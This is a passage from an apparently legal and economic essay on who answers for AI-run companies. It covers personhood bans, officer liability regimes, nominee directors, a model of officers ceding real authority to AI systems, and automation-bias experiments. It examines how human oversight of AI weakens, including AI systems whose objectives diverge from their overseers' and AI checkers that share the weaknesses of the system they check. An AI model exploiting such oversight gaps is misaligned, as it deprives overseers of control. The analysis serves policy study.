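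The bill's property clause would attribute all assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Read literally, that could include a pensioner's savings that an automated investment service manages. A court would surely avoid that result, but the wording suggests that the drafters were thinking about AI systems that hold their own assets and not about ordinary companies that use software.

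### When the real decision-maker is not a person

English law has two doctrines for people who direct a company without being formally appointed as directors. A *de facto* director acts as a director without a valid appointment. A shadow director gives instructions from the background that the official directors are accustomed to follow. The law can impose directors' duties on both, and a court can disqualify them from running companies.

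Suppose a court has banned a man from being a director after a fraud. He has his nephew register as the sole director of a new company and tells the nephew every week what to sign. The uncle is a shadow director, even though his name appears on none of the documents.

If the nephew takes his weekly instructions from an AI system instead, the doctrine has no one to apply to, because UK law defines both "director" and "shadow director" as a person. Australia's definition of a company "officer" is broader and, as Blycha and colleagues set out, covers anyone who takes part in the company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. An AI system can easily do both, but this definition is also limited to persons. The US exclusion laws would make this gap harder for a court to close, because they prevent judges from interpreting "person" to include AI systems.

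Reading it generously would achieve little anyway. If a court disqualified a program from company management, the nephew could install another copy the next day. The court also could not recover money from a program that owns none.

A more promising approach is to look for a person behind the software. If the uncle wrote the instructions that the AI system follows, and changes them when he wants a different answer, he is still giving the directions, and a court could probably treat him as a shadow director. Proving this would require the system's configuration and a record of who changed it. The software vendor is less likely to qualify, because it may sell the same product to thousands of companies without knowing what any of them does, and under UK law, giving directors professional advice does not by itself make someone a shadow director.

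Sometimes there will be no such person. The nephew may have bought a general-purpose system, asked it to run the company and never looked at it again, and nobody else has told it what to do. The old doctrines were designed to find a hidden human, but here the only human is the nephew. The law can hold him responsible for neglecting his own duties, but there is nobody behind him who understood the decisions and could be held responsible for them.

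### The case for the bans

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known argument against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), before the state laws were passed. They were responding to a suggestion by the European Parliament that the most sophisticated robots might one day have a status as "electronic persons". They accept that lawmakers can give legal personality to almost anything if it is useful, but object that people would use an artificial person as a liability shield by giving it obligations they would otherwise bear themselves. Anyone it harmed would then have a legal claim against something that a court has no good way to punish or make pay.

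*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, but the victim could not collect any money from a car with no assets.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank adds that the liability shield gets stronger as the owner creates more legal persons, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. A hypothetical operator might have 100 delivery robots and $1 million. If one company owns everything, a pedestrian with a $300,000 claim gets paid in full. If each robot is a separate legal person with $10,000, the pedestrian collects only $10,000 and cannot claim the other $990,000.

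Ordinary companies can already shield their owners from liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had hit a pedestrian, and its owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged. Someone who wants to avoid liability for a fleet of robots can use LLCs in the same way. Cheaper AI persons would make the problem worse, but banning them would not stop owners from using ordinary companies. The shielding problem is therefore a good reason to refuse AI personhood, but a better reason to police underfunded companies, which the Ohio and Missouri bills at least attempt.

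Hoel and Aguirre worry about unpaid damages, but they also argue that even company-like rights for AI systems, including the creation of machine-only corporations, would put society on a slippery slope toward humans losing power. They want a natural person in control of every AI system, compulsory registration, and decisions that a court can read. Those measures go well beyond the four enacted laws and deal more directly with software-controlled companies.

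*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is less worried about AI-run corporations. It treats the "off-switch" problem as already solved for corporations, because a state creates them and can dissolve them, whereas it cannot revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. The state does have that legal power, but someone has to notice the company and start proceedings, and Bayern's argument about winding up suggests that the company could carry on for years after that. A court order also does not stop a program running on a server abroad.

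### The case against the bans

AI Frontiers calls the exclusion laws premature. It accepts that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but says future agents might have goals and need money or computing power to pursue them. If such an agent could own assets, a court could take them away, which would give the agent a reason to obey the law. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that property and contract rights could be useful in this way. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, reports that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI itself as well as the company that made it.

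The incentive argument for AI personhood is strongest where no human is clearly at fault, because a victim who must prove negligence may be unable to show that anyone could have foreseen what an agent did. But AI Frontiers also mentions strict liability as a possible solution, under which the owner pays without any proof of fault. That would compensate the victim whether or not AI systems respond to fines. AI Frontiers accepts that the effect of personhood on AI behaviour is unclear, so the incentive argument supports research more than granting personhood now.

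Another complaint is that the bans are permanent. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article and runs an organization called The Harder Problem, notes that none of the laws or bills he examined expires or requires a scientific review. He proposes a ten-year sunset clause, or a compulsory reconsideration if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Much of his concern is about consciousness, on which legislatures have no special knowledge. His remedy would also suit company law, and supporters of the bans would give up almost nothing by accepting it. But any legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Tennessee could remove its exclusion through the same formal process it used to add it, though AI Frontiers is probably right that laws are harder to undo than to pass.

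The bans could also block legal forms that turn out to be useful. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) describes a proposal by President Javier Milei of Argentina for "non-human corporations", and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a legal entity composed of many AI agents. The enacted laws are a smaller obstacle to such entities than critics of those laws sometimes suggest. Under North Dakota's definitions, an A-corp would probably be an "organization" and therefore a person, even though the AI systems inside it would not be. The Ohio and Missouri bills would be a serious obstacle because they would void the appointment of an AI manager, and a type of company designed to be run by one could hardly operate without it.

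Those bills could also hurt the people they are meant to protect. If an agent with no known owner defrauded a retired couple and kept $2 million in bitcoin in a wallet it controlled, Ohio would treat any attempt to hold the agent liable as void, and the couple would have nobody else to sue. Yet they might not need AI personhood to recover their money. As Alexander and colleagues explain, courts have long been able to take control of property whose owner is absent or unknown through a case against the property itself. Such cases are named after the property, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), and don't require a court to treat it as a person. A judge could perhaps take control of the wallet in the same way, provided that someone could obtain the key.

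## Making a named human officer personally answerable

A ban on AI directors does not put a capable human in charge of anything. Lawmakers who want someone to answer for a company often go further and attach personal penalties to particular jobs. Four versions of this idea already apply to companies: criminal liability for US food and drug executives, signed certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the UK's Senior Managers Regime for finance, and oversight duties in Delaware. They differ most in what an accuser has to prove. (Public officials face much narrower personal liability.)

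### Food and drug executives

Under the US responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of an offence they took no part in and knew nothing about. The doctrine is usually traced to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The jury could not agree whether the company was guilty of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, but convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court reasoned that consumers cannot protect themselves against bad drugs, so the law may put the risk on whoever stands "in responsible relation to a public danger".

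The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) explains what that relation involves. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too, and some were still there in March 1972. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing.

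The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore, but his job title alone was not enough to convict him. The 1970 letter mattered because it showed that he had reason to distrust his system of delegation. Three justices dissented because they thought the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it found him responsible.

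An executive can argue in his defense that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, since the law does not demand what is objectively impossible. He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The Court doubted that a company's size alone would be an excuse. Even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a president could still deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

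Park's fine was $50 on each of five counts, although the statute allowed up to a year in prison. Later penalties have been heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster, two executives of an Iowa egg producer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers after a 2010 salmonella outbreak. Each received a three-month prison sentence, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2016. Such prosecutions are rare, and there is little direct evidence on whether the doctrine has made food or drugs safer.

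The doctrine suits AI-run organizations in one respect, because it requires neither knowledge nor intent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system sends out other AI agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user may escape liability because such a general request shows neither knowledge nor intent. The AI's autonomy would offer much less protection against a charge like Park's. But the doctrine covers only some offences, mostly in public health and environmental law.

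The "powerless" defence is harder to apply when software makes the decisions. Suppose a food company's software ships a contaminated batch within seconds, too fast for the president to stop it. If she could have closed the warehouse or switched off the software the week before, a court could find that she had the power to prevent the shipment. If the owner had kept those powers from her, she would have a better defence, and companies could help protect their presidents from conviction by giving them no control. *Park* does not settle whether someone who knowingly accepts a title without power can use this defence. The Court justified the duty partly by saying that executives take these positions voluntarily, which suggests that it might not have been sympathetic.

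### Certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. A separate criminal provision carries up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for knowingly certifying a noncompliant report, and up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so willfully.

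Prosecutors have to prove what the officer knew, which is often difficult. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, was the first executive to stand trial under the criminal provision. Several of the company's former finance chiefs admitted to the accounting fraud and testified against him. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. The chief executive of an AI-run company could more easily claim not to have known about a fraud, and the claim might well be true.

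The part of the certificate that covers internal controls is more useful here. An officer who cannot tell whether the accounts are right can still tell whether anyone tested the system that produced them. Many executives protect themselves by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements, and those managers ask the same of the people below them. This works because somebody near the bottom saw the invoice or counted the stock. In an AI-run company, the last person in this chain would be signing for work that software did.

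If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, another provision can require the chief executive and finance chief to repay a year's bonuses and profits on the company's shares. It applies even without proof that they knew of the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the Securities and Exchange Commission had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

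Some evidence suggests that Sarbanes-Oxley changed conduct, though not entirely as intended. Cohen, Dey and Lys compared US companies' accounts before and after 2002 in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). To improve reported profits, managers relied less on accounting estimates and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The second kind of manipulation costs the company more and is harder for an auditor to challenge. The study cannot separate the effect of the certificates from that of the rest of the Act or the shock of the scandals themselves.

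### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to UK banks since March 2016 and was later extended to most other financial firms. Two regulators run it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and insurers. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, and a written statement sets out their responsibilities.

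The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two routes to personal liability. A regulator can act if a breach occurs in a manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent it. It can also act if the manager breaks a conduct rule, for example by failing to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. The regulator has to prove the failure under either route. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began. The sanctions are a fine, public censure, or restrictions on working in finance, up to a ban.

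Regulators have rarely reached that stage. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports one fine up to September 2020 under a regime that by then covered almost 50,000 firms. The FCA gave later figures in a freedom-of-information response, *Reference Case Number*. Between the start of 2022 and late 2024, it closed 30 investigations into senior managers for possible breaches of the regime, not counting two in which it dropped that part of the case. Of the 30, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. Another 23 remained open, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) compares with 336 FCA investigations into individuals of all kinds.

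Enforcement then increased somewhat. According to the law firm Ashurst, the FCA opened cases against 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven senior managers, three of them chief executives.

Several of the better-known cases concern something the manager did personally. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify a whistleblower. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* covers the chief executive of BancTrust, who in the FCA's view negligently failed to tell the regulator about a freeze on his accounts. A regulator can establish facts like these from emails and bank records. Showing that a manager supervised a large department badly is much harder, and such cases matter most for an AI-run organization.

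Most of the evidence on how the regime affects conduct is opinion. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, the great majority of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator this. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) quotes respondents who valued direct accountability and complained about the cost. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* states that the government wants to reduce that cost while keeping strong accountability. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a bill to remove the more prescriptive requirements had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026.

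### The TSB migration

The closest precedent for making an officer answer for a complex automated system comes from TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018, TSB moved its banking services off a computer platform belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The new platform was built by SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to fix them all.

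The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out the case against Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. He was responsible for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors that had no contract with TSB. In October 2017 the board received a report warning that TSB still did not understand the risks in this supply chain. TSB had also had problems with the services it moved early, including mobile banking and cash machines.

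About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform would be ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and one of the four most critical subcontractors had not yet replied. The PRA later described the assurances from SABIS and its subcontractors as partly "forward looking statements of good intention". Abarca did not ask for an updated letter once the tests were complete, or check whether SABIS had examined what its subcontractors told it. He gave the board one paragraph on the subject, saying he was satisfied that the board could rely on SABIS's confirmation. The 972-page memorandum for the board did not include the letter.

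The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it to £81,620 because he settled early. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, about 600 times Abarca's fine.

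The PRA penalized Abarca for passing on the builder's assurance without testing it. It did not expect him to inspect the whole platform himself, which he could not have done. The same reasoning would apply to an officer who tells a board that an AI system is safe because the system, or its vendor, reported that all checks passed.

But Abarca had far more control than the human head of an AI-run company might have. He knew the supplier, sat on the main committees and had helped to postpone an earlier migration date. He also had two weeks to ask SABIS for better evidence before a single decision to go ahead. An officer has no comparable chance to ask for evidence when an AI system changes thousands of prices or approves thousands of loans a day.

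The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, recognizes part of this problem. It divides the use of AI into five levels of autonomy. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review describes the Senior Managers Regime as robust at the three lower levels, and that no respondent wanted to change its model of accountability. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* adds that the review identifies more difficulty at the upper levels, where humans only approve or observe, because the system becomes more opaque. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that there will be no separate AI rulebook, though the FCA planned a guide to good and poor practice. Until regulators or tribunals decide some cases, managers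 will have to guess what counts as reasonable steps for a system that nobody fully understands.

### Oversight duties in Delaware

Delaware's version applies to the directors and officers of any corporation formed there. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important legal problems to their attention. They are also liable if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just ordinary carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* thought this was possibly the hardest theory in company law for a plaintiff to win on.

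*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' lawsuit continue because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. In the *McDonald's* litigation (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe oversight duties, within their own areas. Shareholders had accused the head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors.

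The usual sanction is damages, which go to the company because the duty is owed to it, and insurers often pay them. In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

A board that lets AI run the business could satisfy *Caremark* fairly easily by setting up a monthly safety report and reading it. If an AI system also writes the report, the directors might learn nothing useful and still have acted in good faith. They may have less legal protection if they rely directly on the AI's advice. Company law often protects directors who rely on other people, but South Africa's version covers employees, advisers and board committees and does not mention algorithms, according to an article in the Daily Maverick.

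The duty also provides very little accountability in Bayern's scenarios. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement remove fiduciary duties altogether. Even if the agreement kept them, someone would have to sue on the company's behalf to enforce them, and in a single-member LLC that would normally be the owner who handed the business to the software.

### What a larger penalty buys

A simple model shows when personal liability improves oversight. Suppose the law fines an officer $5 million for any serious violation, regardless of fault. Without oversight, the chance of a violation is 5% a year. Diligent oversight costs the officer $100,000 a year in time and hired help.

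If oversight cuts the chance of a violation from 5% to 1%, it reduces the expected fine from $250,000 to $50,000. The officer spends $100,000 to save $200,000, so the fine works as intended. But if the system is so hard to check that the chance only falls to 4.8%, oversight saves just $10,000. A rational officer would skip it and ask for $250,000 in extra pay to cover the risk.

Doubling the fine to $10 million makes the company pay the named officer more but does not increase oversight. The officer now asks for $500,000 instead of $250,000, and overseeing the opaque system saves $20,000, still much less than it costs. The fine would have to reach $50 million before oversight saved as much as it costs, and even then a violation would be almost as likely as before.

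| | Fine of $5 million | Fine of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| System that can be checked: saving from oversight | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| System that can be checked: pay needed to cover oversight and remaining risk | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Opaque system: saving from oversight | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Opaque system: pay needed to cover the risk | $250,000 | $500,000 |

A "reasonable steps" rule like the UK's fails differently. Suppose a regulator accepts $100,000 of procedures as reasonable and punishes only officers who skip them. The officer of the opaque system will pay for the procedures because they remove the whole $250,000 risk. The company gets committees, attestations and a full archive, but the chance of a violation falls only from 5% to 4.8%.

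The model leaves out officers' concern for their reputations and careers. Many would also refuse a 5% chance of ruin for any payment close to $250,000. Real fines can be far smaller than $5 million. If Abarca had faced a 5% chance of his £116,600 fine, the expected cost would have been £5,830, less than 1% of his annual income. Someone in his position probably fears losing a career far more than paying the fine.

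### Directors in name only

People are already paid to be named as directors of companies they are not expected to supervise. In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors who between them had held office in more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. A nominee who held that many offices at once and worked 2,000 hours a year could have spent only about two and a half hours a year on each company, which is too little time to supervise much.

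For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries, asking for a company whose ownership would stay confidential. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms were less careful when offered extra money to avoid the standards, and mentioning the standards in the email did not make them more careful.

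The experiment measured whether firms identify owners, not what nominee directors do in office, so it is only indirect evidence about nominees. But many of the same kinds of firm supply nominees, and the results suggest that a rule has little effect when the people who apply it earn money from ignoring it. Someone who needed a human director for an AI-run company could probably find one.

Company law does not excuse directors simply because they are nominees. Vogel writes in IT-Online that directors in South Africa cannot be "mere placeholders". English judges have taken a similar view, and in 1999 one disqualified a resident of the island of Sark who had been a director of more than a thousand companies. But courts usually examine a nominee only after something has gone badly wrong.

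Since November 2025, new company directors in the UK have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the company registrar. Existing directors had a year to do the same. The check makes it harder to register an invented person or use a stranger's name. It also helps a court find the right individual later, which any personal penalty depends on. But a nominee can pass the check with a genuine passport and then take no part in running the company.

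A nominee with few assets also undermines the incentive model. If the officer owns $20,000, a $5 million fine can take no more than $20,000, so a 5% annual risk of the fine has an expected cost to them of about $1,000 a year. The company can therefore pay someone a small sum to be the named officer, however large the fine. Prison is a stronger deterrent for someone with no money, but courts are reluctant to imprison people who did not know about an offence, and a director who lives abroad may be out of reach.

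### The moral crumple zone

A nominee chooses to take a title for money, but other people get the blame without any such bargain. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company that built it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation for which years of automated flying had prepared them badly. Much of the public discussion then focused on pilot error.

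Another example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but misclassified her. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who investigators found had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

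Abarca fits this description less well, since he earned more than £700,000 a year and had enough authority to obtain better evidence. A junior compliance officer at an AI-run lender who has to approve 3,000 loans a day would fit it better. If some of the loans are discriminatory, the company can point to the officer's approval on each one, and the people who chose the software and the workload may escape blame. Blaming the officer is unfair and does little to prevent the next violation, since the company can fill the post again and change nothing else.

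Whether a named officer is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent depends mostly on who bears the legal duty. *Park* places it on people with enough authority to change how the company works. The Senior Managers Regime tries to do the same by requiring the regulator's approval of the most senior managers and a written division of responsibilities. A law that only required "a human" to approve each AI decision would let the company choose the least powerful person available.

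### When officers can refuse to sign

Supporters of strict liability have a good reply to much of this. If the penalty is severe and does not depend on fault, a sensible person will refuse the job unless the company provides the information, staff and authority to do it properly. The law does not need to define good oversight, because the officer will negotiate for it.

Larger penalties can still improve oversight if the company can buy a system that is easier to supervise. In the model, with a $5 million fine, the company pays an officer $150,000 a year to oversee a system that people can check, or $250,000 to accept the risk of an opaque one. A checkable system therefore saves the company $100,000 a year. With a $10 million fine, it saves $300,000. If the checkable system cost an extra $200,000 a year, the company would reject it at the lower fine and buy it at the higher one.

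That is the most doubtful condition for AI, and experiments on human oversight bear on it directly. If no available system can be checked well enough, the officer can negotiate only for money. The company might still leave the riskiest decisions to humans or give up that line of business, which could be a good result, but it will do so only if the officer demands more money than the company gains from the AI.

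The officer also has to bear the penalty personally. UK rules forbid financial firms to pay FCA fines for their staff, and they forbid insurance against those fines. In Delaware, however, insurers often pay for oversight claims, so directors have less reason to demand control before joining a board. An insurer could demand it instead by refusing to cover companies with poor controls, but it would need to be able to assess the AI system.

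Finally, the company must not be able to replace a cautious officer with a careless or penniless one. A bank would find it difficult to do so, because the regulator has to approve the replacement and can ask what the last candidate objected to. The owner of an ordinary LLC needs no such approval. If an experienced manager asks for an off switch and a staff of five, the owner can pay a stranger a few hundred dollars to sign on as the officer instead.

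## How effective control passes from the officer to the AI system

An officer can also lose control of a company even if its owner never wanted a figurehead. Suppose an owner hires an experienced manager, gives her an off switch and a staff of five, and backs her whenever she overrules the AI system. She may still end up approving almost everything it proposes, with a good reason each time.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this pattern between people in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a boss has the right to decide, but a subordinate often knows more about the options. When the boss knows too little, she approves the subordinate's proposal because her own choice would probably be worse. She keeps formal control, but effective control, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, passes to the subordinate.

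### Why a sensible officer stops checking

Applied to an AI-run company, the model has an officer and an AI system looking for the best of several options. It uses five quantities:

- E is the probability that the officer learns enough to pick the best option herself. She can raise it by working harder.
- e is the probability that the AI system finds the option that scores best on its own objective.
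- B is the value of the best decision to the officer.
- α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. The system's favourite option is worth αB to her on average.
- g(E) is what it costs her to learn.

With probability E, the officer finds the best option and gets B. Otherwise she relies on the AI system, which has a proposal with probability e. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

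Learning a little more makes it likelier that she gets B, but she would already have got αeB on average by relying on the system. She therefore keeps learning until the difference equals the cost of the next bit of effort, g′(E):

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Suppose that B = 1 and g = E²/2. Then she chooses E = 1 − αe. (Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty takes prohibitive effort. This simpler g drops that assumption, but the effect has the same direction.) If α is 0.9 and the system finds an option half the time, she chooses E = 0.55. If a better system finds one 99% of the time, she chooses about 0.11. Her legal powers are the same in both cases and she is no lazier in the second, but her own research is worth less because the better system usually has a decent answer anyway.

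| | Weaker system (e = 0.5) | Stronger system (e = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides from her own knowledge | 55% | 11% |
| Officer accepts the system's proposal | 22.5% | 88% |
| Neither finds an option | 22.5% | 1% |
| Value to the officer if α is 0.9, as she believes | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Value to the officer if α is really 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The officer gains a lot from the stronger system as long as its objective matches hers. If she overestimates α and it is only 0.5, she gets 0.54 instead of the 0.90 she expected. Had she known the true value, she would have done about half the research herself and got 0.62, so she loses 0.08 through her mistake. With the weaker system, she would lose only 0.02 through the same mistake, because she would still learn so much on her own. The loss in this example is half the square of the product of e and the error in α, so the same error does more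 harm when the system is more capable.

If half the proposals the officer looked into turned out badly, she would soon notice that α was 0.5. She can overestimate α for much longer if the bad proposals are rare or fall in a part of the business she no longer examines.

The officer's choice of E also depends on when she investigates. If she waits for a proposal, she already knows that the system has found something, so e drops out of the equation and she chooses E = 1 − α, which is 0.1 for either system. Reviewing finished proposals is probably the more common arrangement in an AI-run company, and under it the officer checks little from the first day if she trusts the system's objective.

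A personal fine can make the officer check more, because bad proposals then cost her more. If the fine lowers the average value of the stronger system's proposals from 0.9 to 0.6, she raises E from 0.11 to 0.41. As with the fines discussed earlier, the effect is much smaller if the system is opaque.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, human subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way, so a boss who checks too much gets fewer good ideas. This is part of their argument for leaving a subordinate alone, but there is little reason to expect an AI system to behave the same way. The model also leaves out disasters, because it assumes that the subordinate's favourite option always has some value for the boss. An officer who thought that a proposal might poison customers would want evidence before approving it.

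### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to discount evidence against it. Most experiments on it give people one case at a time and reasonable time to decide, so they test whether a reviewer can catch errors without the pressure of a heavy caseload.

Training does not seem to be enough to keep people from relying on flawed AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The group that received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The other group, which received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six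 cases, scored 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI answer was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI answer, and in 23 of the 25 where no source seemed to. The groups are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the difference is very large. A company that has its AI system attach evidence to every proposal may make the officer less likely to object to the bad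 ones.

In the study, the AI answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. Their review corrected 31 of the system's 92 errors, but they gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the system was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 in which doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but did not reliably beat the AI alone.

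The experiment closest to ordinary company decisions comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. Although they often disagreed with the advice, their disagreements did not remove the discrimination. Replacing the discriminatory system with the fair one helped somewhat more. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports in its summary of the experiment that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

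Effort also matters, as the model predicts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions on a labelling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

Estimates of the size of the bias vary widely. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found such harm in only 0.2% of observations in a crossover trial.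 These figures are not directly comparable, because Dratsch's readers saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, while a good system makes few errors for people to adopt.

The kind of participant may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. This is mildly encouraging for skilled officers, but the experts in these studies knew the task well, and an officer who has let software run the company for five years may not know the work as well.

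### When human review helps

Better-designed review can improve decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three other AI models produced the rating, so the physicians were still partly relying on AI systems to check another AI system. Such a check fails if the systems share the same weaknesses, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive did.

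A new interface does not always improve oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of ways to show people what an AI agent had done. A display that set out the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An officer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate might be worse than a hesitant one.

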